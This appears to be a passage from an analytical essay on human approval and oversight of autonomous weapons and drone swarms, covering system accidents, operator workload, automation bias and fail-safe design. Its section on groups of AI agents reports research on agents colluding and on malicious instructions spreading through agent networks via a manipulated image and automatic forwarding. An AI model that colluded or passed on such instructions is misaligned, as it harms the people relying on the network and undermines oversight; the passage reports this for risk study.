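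Changes to the equipment can also make an approval out of date. Leveson borrows the term *asynchronous evolution* for cases where one part of a system changes and the parts that depend on it do not. The Ariane 5 rocket flew a different trajectory from the Ariane 4 but kept the older rocket's guidance software, and was lost on its first flight. In a group of drones, the operator may have learned that the second drone waits a minute for the result of the first attack. If a software update cuts the wait to ten seconds, her approval now permits something different, although her console looks the same.

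### Guesses that turn into facts

Sensors rarely identify anything with certainty. Problems start when one program sends a guess in a message that can't express uncertainty, and the next program treats the guess as fact. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) lists questions for engineers to ask wherever a machine hands information to a person, including whether the system ignores uncertainty in its inputs or has no way to report uncertainty in its output. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had this problem, because their screen showed a missile symbol with no estimate of how likely it was to be right.

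Passing a guess around can also make it look stronger. Suppose image-recognition software starts from even odds and, after seeing the truck, puts the chance that it is a rocket launcher at 70 per cent, or odds of 7 to 3. The fusion program shares this estimate with a neighbouring brigade, whose own program sends it back as a new report. A program that treats the two reports as independent multiplies their odds to get 49 to 9, or 84 per cent. A third copy raises the figure to 93 per cent, although nobody has looked at the truck again. Larwood and colleagues warn that repeated inputs can have this effect in systems that use Bayesian inference, which updates a probability with each new piece of evidence.

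Unlike in the merged-track case, the drone would attack the vehicle that the operator chose. But she approved an attack on a launcher, and the vehicle may be a milk tanker. A record of the engagement would show a valid approval, a correct track number and a hit on the vehicle she chose.

A message's meaning can change more drastically than this, as it did in the Ariane 5 accident. The guidance unit sent an error message, and the software controlling the rocket's attitude treated it as flight data and issued an unsafe command.

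### One approval, several attacks

Any number of weapons can act on a single approval sent by radio. An approval that the operator meant for one attack will lead to more if it stays valid after the first weapon uses it and the other weapons don't receive notice in time that the attack has been carried out.

The second of the three drones was to dive only if the first missed. Suppose its software assumes the first drone missed if it receives no report of a hit within twenty seconds. The first drone destroys the truck, a jammer blocks the report, and the second drone dives on the people who have run over to help. Once the operator had approved the attack, the second drone would dive unless a report of a hit stopped it. The system that needed her approval therefore contained a veto system, which she may not have known about.

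The risk grows with the number of waiting drones. If each has a 10 per cent chance of missing the report, independently of the others, the chance of at least one extra attack is 19 per cent with two waiting drones and 61 per cent with nine. Jamming would be worse than these independent failures, because it could make every drone miss the report at once.

This matters for an influential argument for human approval. Scharre compares several weapons that attack radars and might use the same targeting software. The HARM, an American homing missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. The Harpy, an Israeli drone, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, but it destroys itself on impact, so it can hit only one wrong target. A reusable autonomous drone with several missiles could keep making the same mistake until it ran out of missiles.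 If a person had to approve each target, she would see the first mistake and could withhold further approvals. Scharre therefore regards approval as a natural fail-safe that limits the damage even if the person sometimes errs.

The argument is good for a single drone that stops after each attack. It is much weaker for a group that can turn one approval into several attacks, because the operator has no second decision in which to stop the group. Scharre's comparison assumes that there are no more attacks than decisions, and someone has to ensure this when drones act as a group.

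### Overrides that conflict

A person's instruction can be safe by itself but dangerous in combination with another instruction. This can happen only when two people, or a person and an automatic safeguard, have power over the same outcome and there is no shared rule about which takes precedence, as with the controller and TCAS at Überlingen.

Two vetoes can also conflict. Suppose an officer in the neighbouring brigade expects the drones to arrive at low altitude and orders the air-defence gun not to fire at anything below 300 metres. Our operator then cancels her attack, so her drones climb to 500 metres and circle, as designed. The gun shoots them down, even though both people were trying to prevent an attack and both machines obeyed.

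The opposite problem is that each person leaves the decision to the other. In 1994 two American fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. According to Leveson, the officer responsible for aircraft surveillance thought her duty to identify and track aircraft stopped at the 36th parallel. The controller for the area north of that line thought she was covering his area too. The Army controlled the helicopters' flights from one base, while the Air Force controlled everything else in that airspace from another. The nearest commander over both was several levels up.

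Accidents may be concentrated in such places. Leveson cites a study of the steel industry by the psychologist Jacques Leplat, who found that 67 per cent of technical incidents with material damage occurred where different groups' work overlapped, although these areas were a small part of the total. The ratio may differ in armies, but the finding is a reason to examine closely the boundaries between units, which tests of a single weapon tend to leave out.

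### Checks that share a mistake

Several safeguards give less protection than their number suggests if they all depend on the same data. In another version of the example, false satellite signals shift every position reading in the area by 300 metres. The truck is next to a clinic, but the map places it in an empty field. One program checks for protected sites near the mapped position, another checks for friendly troops, and both find none. The operator sees a building in the video but, after consulting the map, takes it for a shed. Because the drones' navigation has the same error, they fly to the truck and hit it beside the clinic.

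The Vincennes case described earlier included a human version of this common-cause failure, because the headquarters that agreed to the attack had only the ship's own reports. Scharre's example is the Fukushima nuclear plant, which had defences against earthquakes, power cuts and floods. In 2011, one earthquake cut the grid power and caused a wave that went over the flood wall and disabled twelve of the thirteen backup generators.

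Scharre thinks people offer some protection here, because thousands of soldiers are unlikely to make the same mistake, whereas thousands of copies of one program will. That seems right for errors of judgement, but people offer less protection against errors in the data, since different people who look at the same wrong map will mostly agree.

### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the most pessimistic explanation in his book *Normal Accidents*. He thought that a system with two properties would eventually have a serious accident, even if each year's risk was small. The first is *interactive complexity*, which means that parts affect each other in ways that designers and operators did not foresee. The second is *tight coupling*, which means that one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in.

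Perrow's main case was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. As Scharre recounts it, moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Someone had left a valve closed in the emergency cooling system, and a repair tag hid the light that showed it was closed. A relief valve then stuck open while its indicator failed. All this took thirteen seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the open one.

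Perrow's theory predicts that multi-system engagements will produce some failures nobody thought to list, and that these will become more common as weapons exchange more data and react faster. It also gives a reason to distrust extra safeguards, since each one adds more interactions. Leveson gives the example of a NASA experimental aircraft that carried two versions of its control software in case one was faulty. Every software problem found in flight testing came from the program that managed the two versions, and none came from the simpler control software.

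Scharre accepts most of this and concludes that a person in the loop loosens the coupling. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought it made no sense for the United States to start a nuclear war with five missiles, so he reported a malfunction, and he was right. An approval step lets someone notice that a situation is absurd, but only if that person has enough time and has information that the machines lack. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had neither. In *Assuring Human Control Authority Over Autonomous Systems*, a 2016 presentation about the Pentagon's directive, Narkevicius and Harris similarly call emergent failures "unpredictable and nearly inevitable" in complex systems and want designers to rely on people to detect and repair them. The slides include no measurements to support the claim, and an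 operator can't repair a failure that ends before she sees it.

Leveson agrees that complexity and coupling make systems hard to understand, but explains accidents as failures of control. A controller, whether a person or a machine, needs a goal, a way to affect the system, a model of how the system works and its current state, and a way to observe that state. After the tracks merged at 14:02:10, the operator still had her goal and her veto, but her model was wrong and nothing on her screen could correct it. Leveson's theory predicts accidents when a controller's model is wrong or when several controllers act without coordination. The remedy is to find the constraint that nobody enforced and build it into the design. At the English reactor, that constraint was that the water valve must always open before the catalyst valve.

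So Perrow would expect another accident after the engineers had fixed that one, while Leveson would expect them to find many of the missing constraints beforehand if they looked in the right way. The evidence can't easily settle this disagreement. Perrow's theory is consistent with both an accident after fifty quiet years and fifty more quiet years. Leveson's theory is also hard to test, because an investigator can nearly always name a missing constraint after an accident. The trials she reports analysed past accidents, so they show that her model organises the facts well but not that it would have predicted the accidents.

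Telephone engineers ran into a similar problem as they added services to digital exchanges. Two services could each work properly and still go wrong together, which the engineers called *feature interaction*. Suppose Ann has barred her phone from calling a premium-rate line, and Ben forwards his calls to that line. Ann's son dials Ben from her phone. The barring service checks Ben's number, which is allowed, and the forwarding service then connects the call to the premium line. This is very close to the problem with track 27, because the check applies to a number and a later step changes where the number leads.

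Feature interaction research predicts conflicts where two features respond to the same event, or where one alters something the other relies on. Engineers can look for these by comparing specifications, or write a rule that decides which feature wins. This is more hopeful than Perrow's view, since it turns unforeseen interactions into a list that someone can work through, though a hundred features make 4,950 pairs, before counting groups of three. Leveson's approach instead starts with the harm to be avoided and works down to the parts. Someone who only compares parts may find hundreds of conflicts that don't matter and miss one that runs through the physical world, as when Missouri's decoys affected Jarrett's gun through a radar reflection.

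The comparison also requires both systems' specifications, which became a problem for telephones once rival companies wrote the features. An enemy will certainly not share its own. Feature-interaction analysis is therefore most useful for machines designed to work together. Leveson's questions about who controls what can also help two friendly brigades before they meet. For contact with an adversary, Perrow's pessimism is the most convincing of the three, and Scharre adds that an enemy will look for harmful interactions and cause them deliberately.

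Researchers who study *high-reliability organisations* dispute this pessimism. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power. These operations were complex and tightly coupled, yet had far fewer disasters than Perrow's theory seemed to imply. The researchers credited constant practice, overlapping checks, open reporting of mistakes and a habit of letting whoever knew most decide, whatever their rank; even a junior sailor on a carrier's flight deck can stop a landing.

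The earlier cases partly support this reply. If the captain of Sides had felt free to challenge Vincennes, the airliner might have survived. But the political scientist Scott Sagan later examined the safety record of American nuclear weapons and found enough near-accidents to side largely with Perrow, even though the organisations that kept the weapons took great care. The carrier crews also belonged to one organisation, repeated the same operation thousands of times and could see each other working, advantages that a multi-system engagement may lack. Two brigades whose equipment interacts once, for forty seconds, have little chance to develop such habits, and their machines lack the unease that can lead a crew member to speak up.

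### Groups of AI agents

Researchers have more recently studied groups of *AI agents*, programs built on language models or similar systems that pursue tasks with some independence. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey by researchers from about thirty institutions, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out that developers build and test these agents in isolation, although the agents will soon have to deal with one another. They divide the failures into miscoordination between agents with the same goal, conflict between agents with different goals, and collusion, meaning cooperation that people did not want. They also name seven conditions that make failure more likely, including unequal information, feedback between agents that adapt to each other, and networks through which errors spread. An agent in such a network may do its own work as intended and still contribute to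 serious harm caused by the network as a whole.

In an experiment that resembles the conflicting overrides, Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American driving rules and another on Indian rules. In the experiment, these meant yielding to an emergency vehicle by moving right and left respectively. Pairs of untrained models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the trained models failed in 31 of 40. The result shows that training each agent to follow its own rule more faithfully can make a pair of agents worse at working together. It does not show how often agents will clash in practice, because the researchers chose rules that conflict.

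Another experiment is relevant to guesses and stale information. Hammond and colleagues had a model repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and after each rewrite tested how many factual questions the text still answered. Correct answers fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. Both experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, and current models would probably keep more of the facts. The driving result may hold up better with newer models, because it came more from incompatible instructions than from lack of skill.

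More capable agents will not necessarily make groups safer. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another, except where they must act in a split second or can't exchange messages. Weapons under jamming often face both conditions. Hammond and colleagues also think conflict and collusion could get worse as agents become more capable, since a more capable agent pursues its goal more effectively even when that goal contributes to the conflict or collusion.

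Hammond and colleagues also expect many agents to run on a few underlying models, which would give them the same blind spots and security holes. If one agent proposes a target and another checks it, the check would be weaker if both use the same model. They describe earlier research in which one manipulated image spread harmful instructions through a simulated network of up to a million agents as the agents exchanged ordinary messages. The number of steps grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubled at each step, twenty steps would be enough to reach a million. They also cite a 2024 experiment by Lee and Tiwari in which malicious instructions spread through text alone, because each compromised agent automatically forwarded them to others.

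None of these experiments involved weapons or a person with the power of approval. Larwood and colleagues describe a case closer to the operator's, an imagined air traffic control system in which an AI program recommends the order in which aircraft should land. In their example, if the recommendation keeps changing, or the controller can't understand it in the time available, she may learn to ignore the program even when it is right. She may also accept its advice without understanding it, and the system will record her decision as human approval.

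## How many approvals can one person give with care?

Suppose that before approving a request, the operator needs 20 seconds on average to watch the video, check the map and look for people near the target. She can then review three requests a minute, but she'll fall behind if they arrive at that average rate, because the intervals between them are uneven. She can't use a quiet minute to review requests that haven't arrived yet, and the next few may come together.

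Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how much this matters. In its simplest model, requests arrive at random, independently of each other, at an average rate of λ per minute. One person reviews them in order. Her review times also vary at random, with many short ones and a few long ones, and she could finish μ per minute if she never ran out of work. A request then waits λ / (μ(μ − λ)) minutes on average before she starts on it. With μ at 3, this gives:

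| Requests per minute | Share of her time spent reviewing | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 10 seconds |
| 2 | 67% | 40 seconds |
| 2.7 | 90% | 3 minutes |
| 2.9 | 97% | 9 minutes 40 seconds |
| 3 or more | 100% | Grows without limit |

At 2.7 requests a minute, the operator is idle a tenth of the time, so a supervisor who looked only at how busy she was might think she could take on more. Review times probably vary less than they do in the model. If every review took exactly 20 seconds, the waits would be half as long, but the queue would still grow sharply as requests approached three a minute.

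When requests have to wait, an attack that needs the operator's approval is delayed, but an attack she can only veto may go ahead before she has looked at it. Suppose each weapon attacks after one minute unless she vetoes it. At two requests a minute, 37 per cent of the attacks would go ahead before she had finished reviewing them, and at 2.7 a minute, 74 per cent would. She could do somewhat better by skipping the attacks that had already happened.

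The model also assumes that one request doesn't make another more likely, which is often false when automated systems interact. A column of trucks drives out from under some trees, and ten drones report it within seconds. A jammer stops, and every drone that had lost contact sends the requests it had stored. An enemy can cause such a burst on purpose by switching on a field of decoys. Suppose the operator gets 20 requests at once every ten minutes, and each takes her exactly 20 seconds. Requests still arrive at an average rate of two a minute, but the average wait is now 3 minutes 10 seconds, and the last request waits more than six minutes.

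The approver can nearly eliminate the queue by reviewing requests less carefully. If 2.7 requests arrive each minute, cutting the average review from 20 seconds to 10 reduces the average wait from three minutes to eight seconds. A rule that requires her approval doesn't prevent this, and the log will still record that she approved every attack.

Military software is making requests for approval easier to produce. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the US Army's use of the Maven Smart System, a program that finds targets in sensor data. Twenty people using it matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than two thousand. The paper also discusses Lavender, an Israeli program that searched databases for suspected combatants in Gaza. Early reports suggested that officers had only seconds to review each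 of its suggestions. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and that the program's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had decided to accept. If so, longer reviews might have changed little, because the reviewers would still have applied the same standard.

### Counting machines instead of requests

Robotics researchers usually ask how many machines a person can supervise at an acceptable level of performance, a number they call *fan-out*. *Neglect time* is how long a machine can work usefully without attention. *Interaction time* is how long the person needs to deal with it, including the time to work out what it has been doing. The formula is:

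fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a drone works alone for 100 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, the fan-out (the number of drones one operator can handle) is six. While the operator deals with one drone, the other five keep working on their own.

This works only if the drones take turns. When two need her at once, one has to wait, and a waiting drone does nothing useful. A common correction therefore adds the average waiting time to the interaction time:

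fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

The waiting time depends on the number of drones, so the number used to calculate the wait must match the number the corrected formula gives. If neglect and interaction times vary at random, as in the queueing model, each of four drones waits 13 seconds on average. With that wait, the formula gives 100 / (20 + 13) + 1, or about four drones. Accounting for waiting therefore reduces the estimate from six drones to four.

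Measurements of how many robots one person can supervise vary a lot. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes earlier work by Olsen and Wood in which the benefit of adding simulated robots to a search levelled off at about eight. They expected this number to depend heavily on the task. In a search-and-rescue experiment, *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out (the number of robots one person can control) of 2.30 for robots that could plan and 1.66 for robots that couldn't. There is probably no single limit that holds for all tasks, so anyone who quotes a limit should be able to say which task it applies to.

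The estimates also allow little time for careful judgement. In pilot studies for *FleetScape* (2026), a study of people supervising inspection drones, each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, and taking manual control took about 38 seconds. If every interaction took that long, dividing 263 by 38 suggests that one person could handle about seven drones. But the 38 seconds included only five for taking in the situation, which is most of the job for someone approving an attack.

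*Reverse to Advance* (2026) gives a similar estimate for laboratory robots that occasionally need a person to rescue them. Ten robots would occupy that person for between 8.5 and 30.8 per cent of the time, depending on the task. The paper warns that these averages put no limit on how many robots may need help at once or how long they may wait. In the most demanding task a rescue took 42 seconds, so if all ten robots needed help together, the last would wait more than six minutes. A laboratory robot can stand still until someone comes, but a drone circling over a target uses up its battery while it waits, and the target may leave.

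### A hundred robots and one commander

DARPA, the US defence research agency, tried supervision on a much larger scale in the swarm field exercises of its OFFSET programme. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports on the last exercise, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Two commanders took turns using a virtual-reality headset to direct drones and small ground robots through a mock town. In the main sessions the swarm had 81 to 93 real vehicles, plus simulated ones.

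The researchers measured heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise, and a program used these to estimate the commander's workload every five seconds. About 3 per cent of the usable estimates (377 of 12,181) were above the threshold for overload. Adams and colleagues answer yes, without qualification, to the question in their title.

The overload was concentrated in time. On 16 November the team planned to launch all 91 vehicles at once in front of visitors and to keep as many moving as possible. That session produced 127 of the overload estimates, 70 of them in the first 35 minutes. About one estimate in six indicated overload during the display, compared with about one in twenty afterwards. Some of the strain may have come from the visitors rather than the launch.

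The 3 per cent figure calls for caution, partly because both commanders had helped to build the system and had worked on the project since 2017. The researchers' eye tracker didn't fit under the headset, so the visual part of the workload came from a model made for a different task. One commander rated vision as the largest part of the load.

The task was also much easier than approving attacks. A commander ordered a tactic, such as surveying a building, and software could choose the vehicles. Printed tags stood for civilians, enemies and bombs, and a vehicle that read a tag could look up what it represented. The tags removed most of the judgment that an operator has to make about a truck beside a barn. The exercise is fairly good evidence that one trained person can steer a hundred vehicles with group orders, but it is hardly any evidence that the same person could check a hundred targets.

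The one person controlling a swarm also worked as part of a team. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a second OFFSET team, which settled on five human roles. A commander set objectives and changed the plan, a separate operator turned the plan into orders for the swarm, and others looked after the vehicles. An army that assigned one person to a hundred robots without the rest of the team would get a different result.

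A newer experiment, reported in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), is relevant to bursts. In it, 34 people watched a series of seven-second clips of simulated drones online. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewer had to report its colour and rate the mental effort. The number of drones changed between clips, ranging from 4 to 24.

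Changes of two or four drones had little effect on accuracy. After a small decrease, people often still rated the effort higher than when the number had stayed the same, as if they still felt the earlier load. When the number jumped by eight or more, they were less accurate than people who had been watching a swarm of that size all along. Hunt and colleagues take these patterns from plotted averages and report no significance tests, and only 18 people saw the large jumps. If the effect is real, the queueing model overestimates how well an operator handles bursts, because in the model she reviews the twentieth request of a sudden batch as well as a single one.

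### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

Even an operator who has enough time can rely on the machine too much, which psychologists call *automation bias*. The opposite mistake, rejecting sound advice from a machine, is called *algorithm aversion*.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, they completed ten real ones, each with part of the aircraft hidden and a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds, they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers randomised who gave the advice, how thoroughly the adviser had supposedly been tested, and whether the advice was correct.

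People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a modest background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this to mean that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects the overconfidence.

This switching probably wasn't all bias. Changing an answer is a mistake only when the advice is wrong, and here the advice was right or wrong at random. The participants also had little to lose by taking advice, because they were barely better than guessing at the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in 5 practice rounds, and guessing would have given 2.5.

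For a 2026 study, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the survey group in 9.0 per cent. These shares include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the researchers' statistical model predicts that cadets would follow it 8 per cent of the time and the survey group 18 per cent.

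This is encouraging, since these are people who may one day approve attacks. Training may explain the gap, but the cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft in practice, with 77 per cent correct against 52 per cent for the public. The gap remains after the model adjusts for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI, but it can't adjust for every other difference between volunteers at a military academy in 2025 and members of the public in nine countries three years earlier.

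The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, a doubtful figure that seems to show algorithm aversion is the bigger problem. The stated method was to keep only the trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, which makes about 524 trials with advice. The study counts 516, nearly all of them, so it seems to have included trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

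None of the participants worked a long shift. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when the automation is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose a targeting program is wrong once in 500 requests. An operator who reviews three requests a minute would see a mistake about every two hours and 47 minutes, and after so many correct requests in between, she would come to see checking as a waste of effort.

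In a 2026 opinion article for Military Times, Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, calls a person whose only job is to approve a machine's actions "a design failure". His example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s. It often stopped with error messages that explained little, and its operators got used to pressing P to proceed. Software faults caused six overdoses, three of them fatal. In one case, the operator restarted the machine several times, repeating the overdose.

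Dickerson also argues that attention fades in a job that mostly involves doing nothing. Therac-25 operators had a separate problem, as they saw too many meaningless prompts. The OFFSET commanders had neither problem, because they were busy giving orders, and none of their workload estimates were low enough to count as underload.

### Measuring the operator's contribution

Even a careful operator may have little influence on what happens if she nearly always agrees with the machine. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure this with *entropy*, a number that expresses how uncertain an outcome is. Let *Z* be the outcome, attack or no attack, and *Y* the machine's classification. The human share is:

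H(*Z* given *Y*) / H(*Z*)

The lower term is the uncertainty about whether an object will be attacked. The upper term is the uncertainty that remains once someone knows how the machine classified the object.

Suppose the machine marks 20 objects out of 100 as targets, and the operator attacks 18 of these and 2 of the other 80. The uncertainty about whether she attacks a given object is 0.72 bits without the machine's list and 0.23 bits with it. Her share is therefore 0.23/0.72, or about 32 per cent. If she had attacked exactly the 20 marked objects, her share would be zero.

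Douer and Meyer then work out the share that a perfectly rational operator would have. In their example, a fifth of the objects are real targets, and the operator and the machine observe different signs of them. If the machine tells targets from other objects more than twice as well as the operator does, her share falls below 20 per cent. Above three times, it is close to zero. Her best strategy in that case is to follow the machine, so more effort would not raise her share. They conclude that requiring a person in the loop can be futile, and can leave that person with the blame for results she barely affected.

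Her share is higher if she and the machine's designers disagree about what matters. If the machine is three times as good as she is, her share rises to between 40 and 50 per cent when her threshold for attacking is more than ten times higher or lower than the machine's. An operator who thinks killing a farmer is far worse than missing a launcher will overrule a machine whose designers weighed the two differently.

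The measure shows how independent the operator is, not how careful she is. If she ignored the machine and tossed a coin, her share would be 100 per cent. If she checked every target thoroughly and the machine was always right, her share would be zero. The model also ignores time, so it gives approval and veto the same score, although their results differ greatly when requests arrive faster than she can review them. Its practical use is probably in design, where a low predicted share is a reason to give the operator a source of information that the machine doesn't have, or to stop describing her as a safeguard.

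### What the screen shows

A distant operator knows the battlefield only through her screen. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that an interface gives people effective control only if they find it usable and are trained to use it, and that both conditions become harder to meet as weapons become more complex. One response is to display how the AI reached its conclusion. Puscas thinks such displays matter but warns that they add complications that can weaken control.

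One reason for the warning is that explanations can lengthen the queue. At 2.7 requests a minute, an explanation that adds one second to each review doubles the average wait, from three minutes to six. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can also make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI, according to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti that Kahn and colleagues cite. The review found that the best designs get people to question the machine's output and verify it independently.

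For the truck, that could mean showing the operator the raw video and asking her to mark the launcher before the machine's label appears. The screen should also show how old the picture is, because if a request has waited three minutes, the road may now be full of people.

A display that works well for supervising a swarm may not work for approving attacks. Hunt and colleagues note that heat maps and other summaries can reduce workload by hiding individual machines, but that operators often still need to see single machines to diagnose faults. Someone approving attacks likewise needs to see each target individually.

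### Ways to reduce the load

The table applies the queueing model to several remedies, starting from 2.7 requests a minute and a 20-second review.

| Change | Average wait before review | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 minutes | |
| She takes the most urgent third first | 26 seconds for urgent requests, 4 minutes 17 seconds for the rest | Other targets go stale |
| A forced delay lengthens the average review to 25 seconds | Grows without limit | She can't keep up |
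| A second reviewer shares the queue | 5 seconds | Twice the staff, one check per target |
| A second reviewer checks what the first approves | Up to 3 minutes more | Twice the staff and a longer delay |
| The console holds at most three requests, including the one under review | 19 seconds | It turns away 21% of requests |

Grouping targets reduces the number of requests. If the operator reviews ten trucks together in a minute, she handles ten targets a minute instead of three, but each gets only six seconds. If each truck has a 2 per cent chance of being the wrong target, the group has an 18 per cent chance of containing at least one wrong target. She therefore needs a way to remove one truck without rejecting all ten. The workload was mostly manageable in the OFFSET exercise, which tested group orders, but the exercise did not measure how well people notice a group member that doesn't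 belong.

Ranking requests shifts waiting to the less urgent ones without changing the total. It also gives the ranking software some influence over what the operator approves. If the software misclassifies a milk tanker as a rocket launcher, it will probably put the tanker near the top, where the operator is most likely to feel hurried. Neither the swarm studies nor the aircraft experiments compared ranked requests with unranked ones.

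A forced delay, such as an approve button that stays locked for some seconds, gives people time to check a request but doesn't ensure that they do. A Therac-25 operator could have waited ten seconds and then pressed P. Making people commit to their own answer before they see the machine's is more promising, and it fits what Romeo and Conti found. The aircraft experiments had everyone answer first, so they can't show whether this helped. Either kind of delay works only if requests arrive slowly enough to allow for the extra time.

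If two reviewers each miss one wrong target in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred. But a common-cause failure limits this improvement. If a wrong map would fool anyone for 5 per cent of wrong targets, adding reviewers can't get the misses below 5 per cent. Two people may also each assume that the other is checking. The second reviewer should at least have a different source of information and decide before learning what the first one thought. An experiment could test fairly cheaply whether two such reviewers would catch more wrong targets than two people who split the queue and so have more time for each target.

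Seeded test cases are false requests with known answers, mixed in with real ones. They make errors less rare, which might counter the effect that Lyell and Coiera found, and they measure how many mistakes the operator catches. Airport security uses the method, projecting pictures of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. One test in every 50 requests would use 2 per cent of the operator's time. At three requests a minute, it would take about 14 hours to collect 50 results, and a catch rate of 90 per cent would still be uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way. The system must also never pass an approval of a false target to a real weapon, a danger that airports don't face. Operators might also start to treat any strange request as a test. About half the advice in the aircraft experiments was wrong, so they can't show how people would respond to occasional tests over a long shift.

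**A cap on requests** is the only one of these remedies that directly limits how fast the operator has to work. The console has to discard the excess requests instead of storing them, or she will later be approving attacks based on old pictures. The weapon must also hold fire when its request is discarded. In a veto system, this means the countdown has to stop, or the attack will go ahead without her seeing the request. The queueing model predicts quite clearly how a cap would affect waiting, but the studies of swarms and AI advice did not test whether people with fewer requests use the extra time to look harder. A cap would not suit a ship under missile attack, where discarding a fifth of the requests could mean letting a fifth of the missiles through.

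## What can fail-safe engineering guarantee?

In 1870 the American inventor William Robinson installed an automatic railway signal at Kinzua, Pennsylvania. A train entering a section of track moved a lever, which closed an electric circuit and set the signal to danger. A second lever further on set it back to clear. The railway was satisfied, but Robinson looked for weaknesses and found serious ones. According to the American Railway Association's *The Invention of the Track Circuit* (1922), the signal showed clear if a wire broke or the battery failed, even with a train on the track. It also showed clear if a train broke in two and only the front half reached the second lever.

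His 1872 design reversed the role of the electricity. A battery at one end of the section sent current through the rails to an electromagnet at the other end, and the signal stayed at clear only while the current reached the magnet. A train's wheels and axles connected the two rails and diverted the current. The magnet then lost power, and a counterweight swung the signal to danger. A dead battery or a broken wire also cut off the current, and so stopped the trains.

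Robinson's signal uses the basic fail-safe method, in which permission needs a constant supply of energy and stopping needs none. A drone that could attack only while it received a continuous radio signal would use the same method. The method's guarantee covers only the faults that the designer thought of. If the magnet's moving part jammed in the clear position, Robinson's signal would still let a train run into the one ahead. *Fail Safe*, a paper for railway signal engineers, defines the term as a quality of both the equipment and "the system within which it is used".

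### What is the safe state of a weapon?

Robinson knew which way the signal should fall, because a stopped train is nearly always safer than a moving one. Industrial engineers usually know which state is safe too. IEC (2003), a standard for chemical plants and similar sites, covers equipment that can "place and/or maintain the process in a safe state". But people can choose the wrong state. At the English reactor described earlier, the programmers treated leaving every control alone as the safe state, and the reactor overheated.

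Holding fire is a suitable default for a drone attacking a truck, but not for a ship's gun facing an incoming missile. The right default for the gun can change within seconds, so engineers can't build it permanently into the hardware.

A weapon in flight cannot stop in midair, so it can only fly on, turn away, destroy itself or fall to the ground unarmed, and any of these may hurt someone. The F-15E crew over Serbia were able to direct their weapon into an empty field because they could see one.

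### Fuzes: two signs of a real launch

A fuze sets off a munition's explosive. It has to keep a shell harmless through years of storage and handling, then arm it soon after firing. The American design standard for fuzes is MIL-STD-1316. Redington (2024), a US Army engineer, says in the presentation *Proving Fuze Safety* that fuzes up to the First World War mostly relied on one safety mechanism, and that Second World War fuzes introduced the requirement for two independent physical signs of launch.

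The fuze must have at least two safety features, each able to prevent arming by itself and each released by a different physical condition. At least one feature must respond to something that happens only after the launch begins. In an artillery shell, the two conditions are typically the violent acceleration in the barrel and the spin from the barrel's grooves. A shell that falls off a truck is jolted but doesn't spin thousands of times a minute, so it doesn't arm. Acceleration and speed would not count as two conditions, because one produces the other. The fuze must also delay arming until the shell is a safe distance from the people who fired it.

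*MIL-STD-1316E*, an earlier edition of the standard, sets limits on failure for each phase, and Redington lists the same figures for the current one:

| Phase | Fuze arms too early | Munition goes off too early |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone starts the arming sequence | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before the munition leaves its launch tube | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before it reaches a safe distance | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

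The limits on arming loosen as the launch proceeds, because by then someone has deliberately fired the munition and it is moving away from them.

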